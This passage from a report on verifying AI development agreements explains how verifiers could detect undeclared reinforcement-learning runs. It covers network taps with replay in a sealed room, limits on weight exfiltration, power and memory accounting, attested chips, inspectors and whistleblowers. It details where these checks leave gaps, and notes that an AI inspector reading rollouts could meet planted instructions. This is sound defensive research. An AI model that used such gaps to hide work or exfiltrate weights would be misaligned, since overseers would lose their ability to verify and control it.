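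7. Each set then tests whether the work followed the agreed rules, for instance by checking that the model was on an approved list. A result leaves the room only if all three agree. If they found no problem, it contains nothing but the challenged hashes.

The replay needs powerful chips, which the verifier may not trust. A small, simple computer that the verifier does trust therefore sends the request to those chips and compares their output with the recorded answer. It doesn't give the chips the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip can't copy it to fake a match.

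Cankaya also argues that exact replay doesn't require slower, batch-invariant generation. The developer would record the chip type, the weights, the software, how it split the model between chips, and the batch size, and the sealed room would repeat the additions in their original order. So far, the evidence is an unoptimised emulator for a model with 4 billion parameters.

### What a tap would reveal about reinforcement learning

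The developer can't choose what the tap hashes, so it has to account for everything that crossed the cable. It also can't invent a run afterwards, because the verifier already holds hashes of the traffic from that time. But a tap gives no direct evidence of work that sends nothing through the cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a tap at the edge of a data centre doesn't directly prevent hidden work. It is meant to stop the results from leaving unnoticed.

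Reinforcement learning mainly produces a new set of weights. If the developer used them to serve customers from the same building, their answers would cross the tap, and a sampled answer would fail a replay with the declared weights. To use them elsewhere, the developer would have to get them out of the building. Cankaya aims to keep hidden channels, such as radio signals and power lines, below about a thousand bits per second. At that rate, one 64-gigabyte copy of the example policy would take 16 years to leave. The limit protects weights better than text, because a small collection of answers for training another model would take much less time.

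*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar design that measures this limit. The better an approved computation predicts the outgoing tokens, the less unexplained information they can carry. If a replay reproduced the tokens exactly, the tokens themselves could carry none.

Taps might suit reinforcement learning better than pre-training because there can be much less data to hash. A large pre-training cluster can move several hundred gigabytes between its machines every second, while all the rollouts of the example run total 131 gigabytes. If the generator and the trainer were in separate monitored groups, a tap between them could record every rollout that reached the trainer and every set of new weights that came back. An undeclared run split between the same groups would add transfers that would have to be accounted for in the manifest, but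 the tap would not record a run that stayed inside one group.

The tap would also help with agents that use the internet, because its hashes would show that a recorded web page entered the building while the agent was working.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya thinks a full system must cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable. Nobody has built one, and the closest device for removing hidden signals from network traffic is a reprogrammed commercial switch. Researchers also still don't know what mix of traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list an open, auditable tap for links of 400 gigabits per second as an unsolved problem. As a stopgap, they suggest network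 cards that sign their own records, which existing clusters could use sooner but which are easier to compromise.

### Accounting for chips and memory

In compute accounting, the developer declares every job on every known chip, the verifier checks that the declarations are true, and the two sides work out whether enough chip-hours remain for a violation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe this method for large pre-training runs and say that agreements may later need to cover post-training too.

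The accounts would have to be far more accurate for reinforcement learning. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the example run would use between 0.17% and 0.65% of them. A 1% error in the accounts could therefore hide the whole run.

Power meters can't provide that precision. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. If an operation can take anywhere from 1 to 1.5 units of energy, a reading of 150 units could come from anywhere between 100 and 150 operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could not rule out on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the machine could do at its declared precision, which is possible because less precise arithmetic runs faster. The tightest restrictions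 they considered, which include rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, reduced the figure to 0.059. For 10,000 A100s, that is still about 1.6 × 10²² operations a day, nearly twice as many as in the example run.

Identifying the kind of work a chip is doing looks more promising than measuring the amount. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a sensor on a chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector fitted only to idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

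Like earlier detectors, this one should flag the trainer's updates in a reinforcement-learning run but not the generation of rollouts. It would be most useful in a building where the developer had promised to do no training. Where training is allowed, the verifier would need to tell declared updates from undeclared ones, which the experiment did not test. At the same false-alarm rate on each of 100,000 chips, there would also be about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

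The verifier could also account for a machine's memory by filling the free part with random data, then asking for random pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it has no room for anything undeclared. This would be better at catching a hidden trainer than hidden generation, because a trainer for the example policy needs 384 gigabytes for its weights and optimiser state, whereas undeclared rollouts could come from a model already in memory for customers. Filling a group of machines this way between jobs would also erase leftover weights and rollouts. Cankaya estimates that filling would take tens of minutes for ordinary memory and hours for solid-state drives, during which the machines could do little other work. Experiments on wiping have begun, but he knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can identify which server holds the data.

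Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that text can pass but the much larger gradients can't. That would hamper a large pre-training run, but a single group of 128 chips could supply all the chip-hours of the example run in 4 to 15 days without communicating with another group.

### Attested hardware

An attested chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of which software it loaded. In principle, this is the most direct evidence of completeness, because every job on the chip would have to appear in its signed log. A verifier could look for undeclared trainer programs and confirm the versions of the declared ones. But the logs would also have to cover ordinary processors, where rule-based graders often run, because a record from the AI chips alone could leave out the program that assigned the rewards.

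Whether a verifier can trust the signature depends on who the verifier is. A domestic regulator might accept the chip manufacturer's word, but a rival state would worry that the manufacturer or its government had built in a way to forge the logs. Cankaya points out that researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and advises the field to stop pursuing processors that both sides could trust. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel address the risk that someone with physical access might extract the key. They identify chips by their physical peculiarities rather than by a key, and re-identified up to 100% of them in small tests. This would help confirm where a chip is, but not what it is computing.

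Estimates of the time needed vary with the design. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor for existing chips in less than two years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate six to ten years for new chips built for verification. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the tamper-resistant monitoring needed to trust a chip's own readings does not yet exist.

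### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors could start almost immediately by counting chips, installing cameras and checking that no chips leave the building. They would then know how much hardware was available for reinforcement learning, but not what it was being used for. These checks also work only in buildings the inspectors know about. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that Cankaya's design fails if a government can help its companies build data centres in secret. Cankaya agreed, and said the problem was more political than technological. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings. Even then, a small shipment that escaped tracking would matter, because it could be enough for a small reinforcement-learning run.

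Staff may know about a run that no instrument would detect. Someone who wrote its tasks could explain what it was for, which power readings can't show. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are cheap and have precedents in other fields, but Baker and colleagues note that their success depends on how many people are involved in the run and how loyal those people are. A run short enough to finish in an afternoon may need only a few people. The same limit applies to outside assessors working inside a company.

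Human and technical evidence would be more useful together. Random sampling would probably miss a short undeclared run among months of traffic. If a whistleblower named the day and the cluster, the verifier could challenge the hashes from that day, even years later, as long as the developer was still required to keep the data.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

A complete record of reinforcement learning would be very valuable to a competitor. The tasks and graders show which abilities the developer is working on, and another company could train a model on the rollouts. Some tasks may also contain conversations with users. In Cankaya's design, none of this leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form. But the sealed room would contain a computer that the verifier controls and that has access to the developer's weights and data. Even a deliberate malfunction that blocked a result could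 convey one bit of information, so the two sides would have to limit how many malfunctions they tolerate.

The verifier also needs to know roughly what kind of traffic it is challenging, because a randomly chosen hash might belong to a software download. The developer could publish general labels for stretches of traffic, such as "rollouts" or "file transfer", but these would reveal how many runs it carried out and when, which it may want to keep secret.

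Some questions need judgement, such as whether a task teaches a forbidden skill. Cankaya cites a protocol in which an AI inspector reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer discloses at most two bits, so 10,000 answers disclose at most 2.5 kilobytes. That is far too little to leak a model's weights but enough to leak a short grading program, so the developer would want to approve the questions in advance. The inspector would also have to resist instructions planted in the text it reads, especially when it reads rollouts, which another AI model wrote.

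The developer must keep the original data for as long as the verifier may challenge them, but a user may be entitled to have a conversation deleted. Better hardware can't resolve this conflict. An agreement could keep such conversations out of reinforcement learning or specify how a developer proves that a deletion was legitimate. Without such a rule, the verifier couldn't tell a legitimate deletion from a missing record.

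### Faults and cheating

When a challenge fails, the verifier has to work out why. If the data match the hash but the replay gives a different result, the developer may have lied, the recorded settings may be wrong, or a machine may have malfunctioned. The format of the record can also cause a mismatch. An early version of the system in *Auditability Is Not One Property* included a counter in the record that had no effect on training, so two runs with identical updates produced different hashes.

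Hardware errors are certain to occur in a large run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect about 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a pre-training run of 10 million chip-hours, so a verifier who replayed 1% of such a run would encounter about one to ten. In reinforcement learning, an error in the generator can change one token and everything written after it, an error in the grader can reverse a reward, and an error in the trainer affects all later weights. But if the record includes the full state after every step, each replay starts from recorded values, so only the faulty step will fail.

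Repeating the check on another machine would show whether the verifier's own equipment was at fault. If the mismatch remains, the pattern of errors may help show whether it was accidental or deliberate. Hardware errors tend to be random or to follow known causes, such as a failing memory chip or overheating, so the developer should record which machine did each piece of work. Deliberate changes are more likely to have a common purpose, which a verifier can look for by reading the affected rollouts and rewards. A hundred errors that all raised the rewards for one kind of answer would be hard to blame on faulty chips. Two or three errors might be too few to show a pattern.

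Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as a violation. But the checks would deter little if the developer could blame every mismatch on a malfunction. To deter cheating, the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss must exceed the expected gain. With a 10% chance, the loss must be more than ten times the gain, and doubt about the cause of a mismatch lowers that chance. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system first to learn which false alarms are typical, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or malice. He does not say what those investigations would be.
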